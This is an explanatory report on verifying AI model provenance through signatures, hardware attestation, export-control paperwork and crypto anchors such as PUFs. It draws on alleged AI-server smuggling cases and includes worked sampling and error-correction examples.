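# Binding AI Models to Hardware and People: Crypto Anchors, Attestation and Their Weaknesses

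## What does a provenance claim say, and what has to be bound to make it checkable?

The provenance of an AI model is its history: who made it, from which data and code, on which machines, and how it has been changed since. A provenance record is signed metadata that describes this history. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), compares it with a software bill of materials, which lists what is in a piece of software. Signed provenance adds how it was made, in a form that exposes tampering.

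People want such records for different reasons. A company that downloads a model from a public hub wants to know that nobody has inserted malicious code into it. For open-weight models, whose learned parameters (the weights) anyone can download, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives two basic questions: "What model is this?" and how has it been modified since its release? A regulator or a foreign government may care more about how many chips the training used, who owned them and where they were.

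Anyone can type a provenance record. Checking one requires bindings, which are ties that a stranger can test between a name in the record and the person, file or object behind the name. An invented claim will serve as the example throughout:

> The model with digest *h* was trained by team T on 64 listed accelerators at facility F.

An accelerator is a chip built for the heavy arithmetic of AI, most often a graphics processor (GPU). The digest *h* is a short number computed from the model file, and the list contains 64 serial numbers. "T", "F" and the serial numbers are identifiers, which refer to things but prove nothing by themselves. IBM Research's *Crypto Anchors* makes the same point about all kinds of goods, since a forger can easily copy many printed or attached identifiers onto a cloned object. To check the whole claim, a stranger needs five bindings.

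| Link | What the binding has to establish |
|---|---|
| Person to key | The signing key on the record belongs to team T, and only T's people can use it |
| Key to file | T's signature covers this exact model file |
| File to computation | This file came out of a training run on machines whose software someone measured |
| Machine key to chip | Each of the 64 machine signatures comes from a key inside one particular, genuine chip |
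| Chip to place and owner | Those 64 chips stood at F, in the stated owner's hands, during the run |

Each link in a provenance claim needs its own evidence. A valid signature on the file does not verify the serial numbers, and proof that a chip is genuine does not verify the address of the building.

### Digests and signatures

A hash function computes a short, fixed-length digest from a file of almost any length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest for any file shorter than 2^64 bits (more than two million terabytes), which is enough for any model. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls such functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a file that has a given digest, or to find two different files with the same digest. Any change to the file will almost certainly change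 the digest.

Because it is hard to find a file that matches a given digest, an outsider cannot pass off a substitute under the published *h*. It is also hard to find any two files with the same digest, which constrains team T as well. Otherwise, T could prepare two models with the same digest, show the harmless one to an auditor and ship the other.

A digest identifies one exact sequence of bits. If T reduces the model's numerical precision or trains it for one more step, the new file has a new digest and needs its own record, even if users would notice no difference.

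Anyone can compute a digest, so a digest alone does not point to an author. That is the job of a digital signature. The signer holds a pair of mathematically related keys, as NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes: a private key, which the signer keeps secret and uses to sign, and a public key, with which anyone can check the result. In the example, T's release engineer computes *h* from the finished model and writes a record that contains *h*, the team's name, the 64 serial numbers and the name of the facility. She then signs the record's own digest. With H for the hash function, *sk* for her private key and *pk* for her public key:

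σ = Sign(*sk*, H(record))

A buyer receives the model file, the record and σ. The buyer checks that Verify(*pk*, H(record), σ) returns "valid", which ties the record to the key, and that H(model file) equals the *h* inside the record, which ties the record to the file. Without the second check, the buyer could have a properly signed record that describes a different model.

The scheme depends on keeping *sk* secret, because anyone who copies it can sign as T, and on the underlying mathematics being hard to break. NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to resist a large quantum computer, and in August 2024 the US Secretary of Commerce approved two signature standards designed to do so, according to NIST's *Digital Signatures*. The choice of standard matters most for records that must stay verifiable for decades.

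A fuller record would hold much more than the one-line claim. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list six groups of training claims that a developer can bind to a model's digest:

- the datasets, with versions and sampling rules
- the training scripts, configuration and code commits
- the software environment and library versions
- the training settings, such as learning rate and random seeds
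- the type of accelerator and its driver versions
- start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and the digests of the output files

A signature covers all of this together with the digest, so moving the claims from one model to another makes the check fail. The hardware entry, though, gives only a *type* of accelerator. A record of this kind could support the statement that T used a certain model of GPU, but not a list of 64 individual chips. Supporting that list requires the machine-key-to-chip link.

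### Certificates and roots of trust

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed, but not who they are. NIST gives the example of a stranger who generates a working key pair, signs a message with it and claims the signature is the US President's.

A certificate is a statement, signed by a party that the checker trusts (a certification authority), that a given public key belongs to a given owner. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets out the format that the Internet uses. It allows the authority to base its statement on a technical test that the applicant holds the private key, on presentation of that key, or on the applicant's own assertion. Two certificates with equally valid signatures can therefore rest on very different amounts of checking.

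NIST warns that careless checking can also make a dishonest applicant appear to be the source of another party's messages. If the authority never tests whether applicants hold the private key they claim, a rival company could register T's public key under its own name. T's signatures would then verify as the rival's, without the rival forging anything.

The buyer may not know the authority's key either, and then needs a second certificate for that key, and perhaps a third, forming a certificate chain. Microsoft's *Certificate Chain* lists the usual checks for each certificate: its signature verifies under the key in the certificate above it, it has not expired or been revoked, and it complies with the policies set in the certificates above it. The chain ends at a root of trust, a key or component that no further certificate covers and that the checker assumes is correct. Whoever controls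 the root's private key can certify any key, including a false one for team T.

The same structure works for machines. A chip maker can issue a device certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine device. But keys are only data, and IBM Research points out that whoever generates a device's key pair might keep a copy and reuse it in several devices. One way to tie the identifier to the silicon is to use a crypto anchor, a property of the object that is hard to clone, forge or move.

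### Attestation

So far, team T has been describing its own work. Attestation adds signed evidence from a device about its identity and the firmware or software it has measured. Measuring software means hashing it before it runs and keeping the digest where the software cannot alter it. The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023 as RFC 9334. In its example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating-system kernel, and the kernel could then measure an application. Nothing measures the read-only code, so someone has to vouch for it. This makes it a root of trust in the same sense as the key at the top of a certificate chain.

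RATS divides the work among several roles. The *attester*, here a server at F with its accelerators, produces the evidence and signs it with its attestation key. The *endorser*, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device measures and signs correctly, for instance through a device certificate. The *verifier* checks the evidence against these endorsements and against reference values, which are the measurements the expected software would give. The *relying party*, such as a buyer who pays or a regulator who grants a licence, acts on the verifier's result.

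Birkholz and colleagues compare one arrangement to a passport. The citizen is the attester, the birth certificate is the evidence, the passport office is the verifier, and the border desk is the relying party, which accepts the passport without seeing the birth certificate. In another arrangement, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier, as an employer might call an applicant's former employer. One organisation may hold several roles, and the combination matters for a provenance claim. If team T also runs the verifier, a buyer who accepts the result must still rely on T's word.

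A measurement signed in March still has a valid signature in October, even if the machine has changed since. To detect old evidence, verifiers commonly send the device a nonce, a fresh random number that the device includes in what it signs. A matching nonce shows that the device signed after the verifier sent the number, but the device may have taken the measurements much earlier, at start-up.

A buyer who sends a nonce to the 64 accelerators months after the training run learns only about their present state. Evidence about the run must date from the run, so the buyer has to rely on whoever issued the nonces or kept the clock at the time.

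Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, combined these pieces in a small experiment. He used a software emulation of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores measurements and signs them. One register held a digest standing in for an AI model, and the signed evidence also covered a nonce and a digest of a record of an AI agent's actions. Verification passed when the state was correct and the nonce was fresh. When he changed the model's digest, the signature still verified but the measurements no longer matched the reference values. Verification also failed when he presented old evidence under a new nonce, or a forged record with genuine evidence. Sokolov claims only that the protocol works. An emulated chip gives no hardware guarantee, and he did not measure an actual model file.

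Birkholz and colleagues point out that an endorsement covers every device of a kind. A company that lets only its own laptops onto its network therefore needs more than the manufacturer's endorsement that a laptop is genuine and healthy, because the endorsement does not show who owns the laptop. In the example, 64 valid attestations from 64 genuine accelerators likewise do not show who owns the accelerators or which building they are in.

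### Unaltered, authentic and true

Discussions of signed records often confuse integrity, authenticity and truth. A record has *integrity* if nobody has altered it since signing, and *authenticity* if it comes from its stated source. It is *true* if the events it describes took place. According to NIST, a digital signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's description does not include assurance that the information is true.

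Suppose team T actually trained the model on several hundred accelerators at a different site, G, and wants to hide this. Facility F has 64 idle accelerators. The release engineer copies their serial numbers into the record, enters F as the training site, adds the correct digest *h* and signs with her certified key. The false claim then passes every check: the buyer hashes the file and gets *h*, the signature verifies, the certificate chain leads to a root the buyer accepts, nothing has expired, and an inspector who visits F finds 64 accelerators with the right serial numbers.

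The signature still helps the buyer, who can use it to show a court or a regulator that T made the statement, and T will find that hard to deny. This helps hold T accountable after the fact, but only if someone discovers the truth by other means.

Publishing the record on a blockchain, a shared ledger built so that no single party can rewrite it, does not help with this problem, because the ledger protects T's false statement as well as it would a true one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between cryptography and AI, lists the belief that a blockchain record of provenance proves provenance as a common misconception.

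With ordinary software, the buyer could also rebuild the program from its source code and compare digests. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, explain that this fails for trained models because training involves randomness, so a second run does not reproduce the weights bit for bit. A matching digest therefore authenticates a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) but does not show whether the recorded procedure produced it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* goes further, calling it infeasible "even in principle" to verify weights against most training pipelines.

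That verdict may be too sweeping, because a checker does not have to repeat the whole run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes re-running selected segments in a data centre that both sides trust, to check whether each reaches its claimed end point. It also proposes that individual chips save and sign snapshots of the weights in their memory during training, which it estimated in mid-2025 was one to five years away. If the chips' keys are sound, these snapshots would provide some evidence of the link between the file and the computation, which T's signature cannot.

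Sokolov says of self-made records that "the witness is also the suspect", because the software that writes the record is the software being checked. Hardware attestation adds evidence from a component that the operator did not build, but the buyer then has to trust the chip maker's endorsements, the maker's handling of keys and the independence of the verifier. Sokolov rightly says that this moves the trust question rather than resolving it, though the move can be valuable when the chip maker has less reason to lie than the seller.

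A provenance claim can be true even if the model is unsafe, because it concerns only where the model came from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that no generally effective method exists for detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone planted during training), even with full access to the weights.

### Who might lie, and about what

The *seller*, the party in the story of facility F, already holds a valid key and doesn't need to forge anything. A seller would naturally target the link from file to computation (by presenting a copied model as T's own work or understating the number of chips) and the link from chip to place.

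A *buyer* of the model may alter it and pass it on under T's original record. This attacks the link from key to file, and it works only if the recipient does not check the file's hash against the record. Buyers of chips are harder to deal with because they hold the hardware. They can resell or move it without updating the paperwork, and they can try to extract an attestation key. Birkholz and colleagues therefore stress that in many settings even a device's owner must be unable to access its keys.

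An *insider* abuses legitimate access. At team T, an engineer could sign a record the team never approved, which breaks the link from person to key. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe an engineer who secretly swaps an operating-system release for one with a backdoor before it ships. If the swap happens before signing, the signature covers the backdoored version. At a chip factory, an insider with access to the process that installs attestation keys could attack the link from machine key to chip for many devices at once.

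*Outside intruders* try to gain the insider's position. They may steal a signing key or enter the production process before the signing step. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders planted malicious code in the update process of a network-management product, which opened backdoors at thousands of companies and in the US government. It is easier to remove the provenance record and hope that the recipient does not insist on one. Tan and colleagues assume that signed provenance will often be missing or unreliable, so their proposed checkpoint quarantines a model whose evidence is insufficient.

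A *state* can do all of these things and has powers the others lack. It may own facility F and decide who enters. It can order team T to sign, and it can put legal pressure on a certification authority or chip maker in its territory, which would compromise a root of trust and every certificate below it. Its most likely targets in the example are the link from file to computation and the link from chip to place, since an agreement to limit training would depend on those links. A rival government has to decide whether to accept a root key controlled by a company subject to the other state's laws.

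## What do serial numbers and shipping records prove, and how have they been faked?

Finding out where 64 accelerators are and who owns them starts with paperwork. The maker gives each product a serial number, the server builder lists the parts inside each server, and sellers, carriers and warehouses record who held the equipment. US criminal cases since 2025 describe how people allegedly faked such records, and defendants in a few of them have pleaded guilty.

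### What each record asserts

A *serial number* is the maker's claim that it built one object and gave it that number. An inspector can check the maker's database to detect a number the maker never issued, but this check won't detect a genuine number on the wrong machine, since stickers can be moved. Inspectors can detect a copied number only if it turns up in two places and someone compares the sightings. If the real machine has gone to a country where no inspector will visit it, they will see only the copy and have nothing to compare it with.

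A *hardware bill of materials* lists the components inside a product, with their makers, part numbers and, if it is thorough, serial numbers. AI servers need such a list because a single server can have many serial numbers. Many servers contain a baseboard, a circuit board that carries eight GPUs, so there may be one number for the chassis, one for the baseboard and eight for the GPUs. An inspector can open the case and check the parts against the list, so a forger has to fake the inside of the server as well as the outside. But the list only describes the server as it was when it was assembled. If the owner later removes the GPUs and leaves the chassis in the rack, the chassis number will still match the list, so checking that number alone won't reveal that the GPUs are gone.

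A *custody log* records who passed which goods to whom, when and where, for each handover. For an exported server, these records may be spread across purchase orders, invoices, bills of lading (a carrier's receipts for cargo) and customs filings. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) describes the US customs filing in a sworn affidavit by a special agent at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Exporters must file an electronic declaration for every shipment worth $2,500 or more, and for any shipment that needs a licence, whatever its value. On the declaration, the exporter or its agent enters the export classification number, which determines whether the goods need a licence for a given destination. Sellers may also ask the buyer for an end-user certificate, a signed statement about who will use the goods.

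Signing the entries would protect such a log from later changes. A shared format would let software compare entries from different companies and flag, for example, a server that left a warehouse it had never entered. Neither improvement helps if the goods stop matching the record between two entries, or if the person making an entry lies, as team T did about facility F.

### The Supermicro-linked case

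In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment charging three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The main public account is a U.S. Department of Justice press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which presents all its claims as allegations. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founder and board member of a US server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The release does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) identified the three as associates of the company and noted that Supermicro is not a defendant.

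Advanced AI chips, and servers that contain them, need a US licence for export to China. Prosecutors say neither the defendants nor the manufacturer had one. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives at a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order the servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its site in Taiwan. They went from there to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

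Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. According to the release, at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers were allegedly diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

The manufacturer's own compliance team first had to approve the sales. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and executives at Company-1 gave the team false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. As the orders grew, the team held shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. One check was whether Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to make it appear that the company did, and arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

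The manufacturer then carried out a physical audit of Company-1's stock in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China, and the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, or non-working replicas, in their place. TechRadar, citing the indictment, reports that the auditor was allegedly elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense, while Sun sent him photos and videos of the dummies with their false labels.

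BIS later told Supermicro that Company-1 was diverting its orders, TechRadar reports. The Commerce Department then arranged its own inspection, which took place in December 2025. Before the inspection, according to the Justice Department, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the dummies from the August audit, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, and repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse filmed them. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Sun also allegedly made false statements about the stock to a Commerce Department officer.

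Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, as part of a deal with prosecutors, to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) gives September 2027 as the sentencing date. Sun has now admitted joining a conspiracy to divert these servers, but a guilty plea to a conspiracy count does not by itself admit every act in the indictment. It also proves nothing against the other two men, Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, and Chang, who has not appeared in court.

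No jury has yet tested the prosecutors' account. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. The delay followed his lawyer's disclosure that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, which could produce documents useful to the defence. Authorities in Taiwan detained four Supermicro employees for questioning in July, and Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* describes a Singaporean investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases.

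If the allegations are right, the records failed at two points. The end-user papers were false from the start, so even a perfect log of later handovers would have begun with the wrong customer. The serial numbers may well have been real, since an auditor would expect the stickers to match the invoices, but they were attached to the wrong objects. Checking the papers against the serial numbers would not have helped, because the same people supplied both.

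Reviews of documents have a similar weakness. Gerut reports that a Supermicro board member examined 11 export transactions in 2024, during a wider internal investigation, and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls. The dates in court records suggest that the alleged scheme was already running. If any of the 11 were sales to Company-1, the papers would have named Company-1 as the end user, as they were meant to. The board's second investigation, which ended in August 2026, found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, but it led the company to dismiss or otherwise discipline some staff in sales, technical support and business development.

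### False buyers and false cargo

Dummy servers are an expensive way to deceive, and they are needed only when someone inspects the hardware in person. Other defendants allegedly relied only on paperwork, using front companies, which stand in for the real party to a deal.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes charges against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. In October 2023, English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian hardware company in the name of a Thai firm. 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English allegedly signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and later paid more than $20 million towards the order.

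The scheme ran into trouble over the people and companies involved, before there was any hardware to inspect. When English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into emails about a compliance review, the seller noticed that Zheng's company was based in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai firm was included. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. In April 2024 English allegedly returned to the same seller on behalf of a second Thai firm, with another signed certificate and an order for 500 servers. That deal also failed. All three men are presumed innocent.

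These checks worked because the seller and the chip maker looked beyond the certificate, which proved only that English had signed it. The second order also shows that a seller has to track people as well as company names, because a person who fails a check under one company name can come back under another.

Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the U.S. Department of Justice release *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. The release says they "allegedly" falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. It also covers charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin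 Yuan, whose alleged network put false labels on the chips themselves.

Everything in Fox's affidavit supporting the complaint against Yuan is an allegation. In May 2025 an undercover agent in a New Jersey warehouse watched two men cover Nvidia's product codes with labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. By the next day, someone had taped over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes. New stickers described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan and carried new serial numbers and QR codes.

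The paperwork was just as unreliable. A New York shipping company had been declaring shipments of "adapters" that needed no licence. It left the classification field blank and gave an air-freight facility near Toronto airport as the destination. Its filings named a company in Colorado as the US party behind the exports, but when agents visited the address, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the firm. An invoice on one pallet, however, was for 100 H200 GPUs bought by an Australian company for delivery to Australia.

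In the Supermicro-linked case, worthless machines allegedly carried the labels of valuable ones so that inspectors would think the chips were still there. In New Jersey, valuable boards carried the labels of cheap parts to get real chips past inspectors who were looking for them.

The relabelling also prevented BIS from establishing the part and model of 23 Nvidia boards in the equipment it detained, which was worth about $30.3 million. Fox describes six people who came to check the goods before a payment for their release. They brought an inventory, apparently the smugglers' own, that listed 91 H200 baseboards and 43 A100 modules (the A100 is an older Nvidia GPU). BIS counted 91 H200 baseboards and 20 A100 baseboards, and adding the 23 unidentified boards to the A100s makes 43. These matches suggest, but don't prove, that the inventory identified the boards that BIS could not.

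Agents in New Jersey got little of their evidence by taking labels at face value. They acted on information about the pallets, watched the relabelling in person, searched past export declarations for the shipping company's name and went to the address in Colorado. Each step compared a record with something the record's author did not control. These checks are slow and hard to repeat for every shipment.

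### How many machines should an inspector test?

Opening and testing every server in a large warehouse is rarely practical, so an inspector takes a sample. Suppose that a share *p* of the stock are dummies and that she picks *n* machines at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *p* of being genuine. If the stock is much larger than the sample, the chance that all *n* are genuine is very nearly (1 − *p*)^*n*, which gives:

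chance of meeting at least one dummy = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5% of the machines are dummies and the inspector picks 60 at random to test, the chance that the sample includes at least one dummy is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. This chance hardly depends on the size of a large stock, so testing 60 machines works almost as well in a warehouse of 20,000 as in one of 2,000. For a small stock, such as team T's 64 accelerators, the inspector can test them all.

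| Share of dummies | Chance that 60 random machines include one | Machines needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost certain | 5 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Sampling is therefore likely to expose large-scale fraud but can easily miss small thefts. If 1% of a stock of 20,000 eight-GPU servers were stolen, 200 servers containing 1,600 GPUs would be missing, and a sample of 60 servers would fail to detect the theft more often than not.

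If 5% or more of the machines were dummies, a sample this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. That does not mean there is a 95% probability that the whole stock is genuine. The inspector's overall confidence should also depend on what else she knows about the owner.

The formula assumes that the test always exposes a dummy. If the test exposes a dummy only with probability *d*, the chance of finding one falls to 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*. For example, if 5% of the machines are dummies and careful reading of labels exposes one dummy in ten, the inspector's chance over 60 machines drops from 95% to about 26%. If the stickers are perfect, *d* is zero and a larger sample makes no difference. The alleged August 2025 audit had this problem. With thousands of dummies on show and the real servers already gone, almost any sample would have been large enough if the test had been able to tell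 a replica from a working machine.

The formula also assumes that the inspector chooses which machines to test. If the owner chooses, he can present only the 95% that are genuine, and the inspector will find no fakes however many she tests. The owner also controls what is shown when he supplies the photos or videos. It is safer to make him commit to a full list of serial numbers and locations before the inspector draws a sample from it.

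### What a signed challenge adds

In a signed challenge, the chip must sign a fresh random number with a private key stored inside it. A replica without a working chip has no such key, so *d* rises from near zero to near one for the kind of dummy that prosecutors describe. Moving a sticker with a hair dryer doesn't move the key. The inspector can also recognize the same chip across visits. Some of the dummies in the August audit allegedly reappeared in December with different stickers. A chip that has answered for one entry on a list can't later answer for another without showing that it holds the same key.

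The challenge would also have helped in New Jersey. A genuine board with a false label would still respond with a key that the maker could recognise, which might have identified the 23 boards that BIS could not. The response would have shown that the "adapter" label on the box was wrong. But customs officers would need the equipment to run the test and a reason to suspect that the box contained a GPU.

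Asking a server for a signature takes more work than reading its sticker, because someone has to unpack the server, power it up and connect it. Some genuine servers will also fail to respond because they are broken. If 2% of an honest owner's servers are broken, a sample of 60 has about a 70% chance of including at least one of them. A failure to respond is therefore a reason to open the case and compare its contents with the hardware bill of materials, but it is not enough on its own to establish fraud.

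Even 60 correct answers don't prove that the owner has listed all his machines, which the inspector can check only by comparing his list with the maker's sales records. He may also ship the servers away the day after she leaves. The chips will still answer correctly if he is a front for another company or rents the machines over the Internet to a customer abroad.

A more careful forger could also attack the challenge with a relay. A dummy with a hidden network connection could pass the inspector's random number to the real server in another country and return that server's signature. The inspector would receive a valid signature from a genuine key even though the chip was not in the room.

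## What is a crypto anchor, and how hard is it to copy or move?

A crypto anchor ties an identifier, such as a serial number, to one physical object through a property of the object that is hard to clone, forge or transfer. IBM Research introduced the concept for many kinds of goods, from food and medicines to electronic components. For AI chips, anchors should tie each of the 64 serial numbers in team T's claim to its own piece of silicon and no other.

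### Why a ledger needs an anchor

IBM wanted to combine crypto anchors with blockchains. Suppose a chip maker correctly records on a shared ledger that it sold the accelerator with serial number 17 to team T. A forger then puts the number 17 on a dummy. A buyer who scans the dummy finds the maker's entry, because the lookup depends only on the number. Nothing on the ledger has changed, so the buyer can't tell from it that the dummy is fake.

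Andreas Kind, who managed blockchain work at IBM Research, said at the company's 2018 Think conference that a blockchain was not enough and that the technology had to reach into the physical world, according to TechTarget's *IBM outlines visions for crypto anchors, lattice cryptography*. His example was a malaria test marked with a code of ink dots that a doctor could scan with a phone.

A ledger becomes more useful once the object has an anchor, because the maker can publish a digest of the object's reference measurement there, and nobody can later replace the reference with one that matches a fake. Publishing the raw measurement could be a mistake, though, since in some schemes anyone who knows it can imitate the object.

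### Three sources of authenticity

IBM Research classifies crypto anchors by their source of authenticity, which is whatever a forger would have to reproduce.

A *configured secret* is a cryptographic key installed in an electronic device, such as the key a chip uses to answer a signed challenge. A forger needs the key to imitate the device.

An *embedded security feature*, such as micro-printing, a hologram or security ink, is made with an expensive process. Anyone can read a bar code printed this way, but copying it takes special equipment. IBM Research claims only that the cost should deter most attackers. That may be enough for a box of pills, but it is a weaker argument for AI servers, which averaged more than $200,000 each in the 750-server order described earlier.

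A *physical fingerprint* is uncontrolled variation in a material or a manufacturing process. IBM Research's examples include the structure of leather, the optical characteristics of an oil and the doping of a semiconductor (the added impurities that set its electrical behaviour). Because the variation is uncontrolled, not even the original manufacturer can reproduce it on purpose. The variation can be a side effect of production, or the maker can introduce it, for instance by adding special fibres to paper.

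An anchor must also be hard to move. It can be part of the object, as doping is, or the maker can attach it so firmly that removing it destroys the anchor, the object or some function of the object.

### Enrolment and verification

Every anchor depends on two procedures. At *enrolment*, someone records a reference for the genuine object, usually before it leaves the factory. At *verification*, someone compares the object in hand with that reference. For the physical fingerprint of a chip, the steps are:

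1. **Measure.** The maker sends the chip a set of inputs, called challenges, and reads the responses, often several times each.
2. **Store.** The maker files the challenge-response pairs under the chip's serial number and signs the entry.
3. **Challenge.** Months later, a verifier picks one of the stored challenges and sends it to the chip that carries the number.
4. **Compare.** The verifier counts the bits in which the new response differs from the stored one, and accepts the chip if the count does not exceed a threshold.

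Checking a physical property requires a threshold because two measurements of it rarely agree exactly. Checking a configured secret does not, because a signature is either valid or not.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose responses depend on manufacturing variation. A common type uses SRAM, the fast memory found in most processors. Each SRAM cell settles at 0 or 1 at power-on. Tiny mismatches between transistors push most cells to the same value every time, and the overall pattern differs from chip to chip. Some cells are so evenly balanced that they can settle at either value, which makes the response noisy.

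*On Error Correction for Physical Unclonable Functions* (2015) defines the distance between two responses of the same chip to the same challenge, and the distance between the responses of two different chips. According to *Introduction to Physically Unclonable Fuctions* (2024), identification errors become likely when the ranges of these two distances overlap.

### A worked example

For example, two readings of a chip's 256-bit response might differ in 5% of the bits, or about 13 on average, while readings of two different chips might differ in 50%, or 128 on average. The verifier accepts a chip if at most 64 bits differ.

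If the bits are independent, a different chip passes as often as 256 tosses of a fair coin give 64 heads or fewer:

P(false acceptance) = Σ C(256, *k*) / 2^256, summed from *k* = 0 to 64, ≈ 2.5 × 10^−16

This is well below 10^−14. The chance of rejecting the right chip is below 10^−25.

Real bits are less tidy. According to *DUFT* (2026), a paper on SRAM PUFs, the raw data carry manufacturing bias and correlation between neighbouring cells. The effect on the example depends on which of the two is present:

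| Assumption about the 256 bits | Chance that a different chip passes |
|---|---|
| Independent, with 0 and 1 equally likely | about 2.5 × 10^−16 |
| Independent, but each bit is 1 on 70% of chips | about 1 in 100 million |
| 32 independent blocks of eight identical bits | about 1 in 286 |

Bias lowers the average difference between chips to 42%, which a tester would notice. Correlation is easier to miss because different chips in the last row still differ in 128 bits on average, so a paper that reports only averages would not reveal it. If a verifier compared one impostor with the records of all 64 accelerators at facility F, the impostor would match at least one about one time in five. Testers have to measure many chips to find such correlations.

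All these figures are for a chip that differs by chance. They say nothing about someone who is trying to produce the right answer.

### Turning a noisy response into a key

A cryptographic key with one wrong bit is useless, so a chip that derives its key from a PUF must first remove the noise. *On Error Correction for Physical Unclonable Functions* describes one way to do this. At enrolment the chip produces a response *r*. The maker picks a random codeword *c*, one of 2^*k* bit strings that differ so much from each other that a decoder can repair a limited number of errors. The maker stores the difference, called helper data, and can then delete *r*:

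*e* = *r* − *c*

Later the chip produces a slightly different response *r*′. Subtracting the helper data gives *r*′ − *e* = *c* + (*r*′ − *r*), which is the codeword plus the noise. The decoder removes the noise to get *c*, and adding *e* gives the original *r*. A hash of *r* can serve as the key. Engineers call this combination of error correction and hashing a fuzzy extractor.

The helper data *e* need not be secret, but anyone who reads it has only 2^*k* possible responses left to try. *A Survey on Physical Unclonable Function (PUF)-based Security Solutions* (2019) mentions a code that corrects 30 errors in 255 bits and exposes 192 bits as helper data, leaving at most 63 secret bits. With 5% noise, roughly five readings per million would contain more than 30 errors. That is reliable, but 63 bits are too few for a strong key, so a designer would have to combine several blocks. If the PUF's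 bits are biased or correlated, the attacker has even fewer likely responses to try. Hashing the response makes the result look random but cannot make it less predictable.

### Can software recognise an individual GPU?

Three papers from 2026 describe attempts to find physical fingerprints in ordinary GPUs, using software that times the chip's operations. A GPU contains many processing units, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), that share a cache. The time an SM waits for data depends on its position on the chip, so the waiting times of all the SMs form a map. Small differences between chips can change this map.

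In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured such maps on five rented GPUs, each a different model. They kept an Nvidia RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and took 358 snapshots. The timing of a typical SM varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. Their "topology certificate" contains hashes of the measuring code, its settings and a summary of the timings. A verifier can check the certificate without owning a GPU.

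They also report telling "distinct Blackwell dies" apart with 100% accuracy. But the two dies, both from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, came from different products, an RTX 5090 with 170 SMs and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this does not establish that the method can separate two chips of the same model, which an inspector of 64 identical accelerators would need to do. Because the map is stable, an owner who has recorded it once could also submit the same numbers again. The scheme is therefore better suited to a tenant who runs the probe personally than to a regulator who receives the result from the chip's owner.

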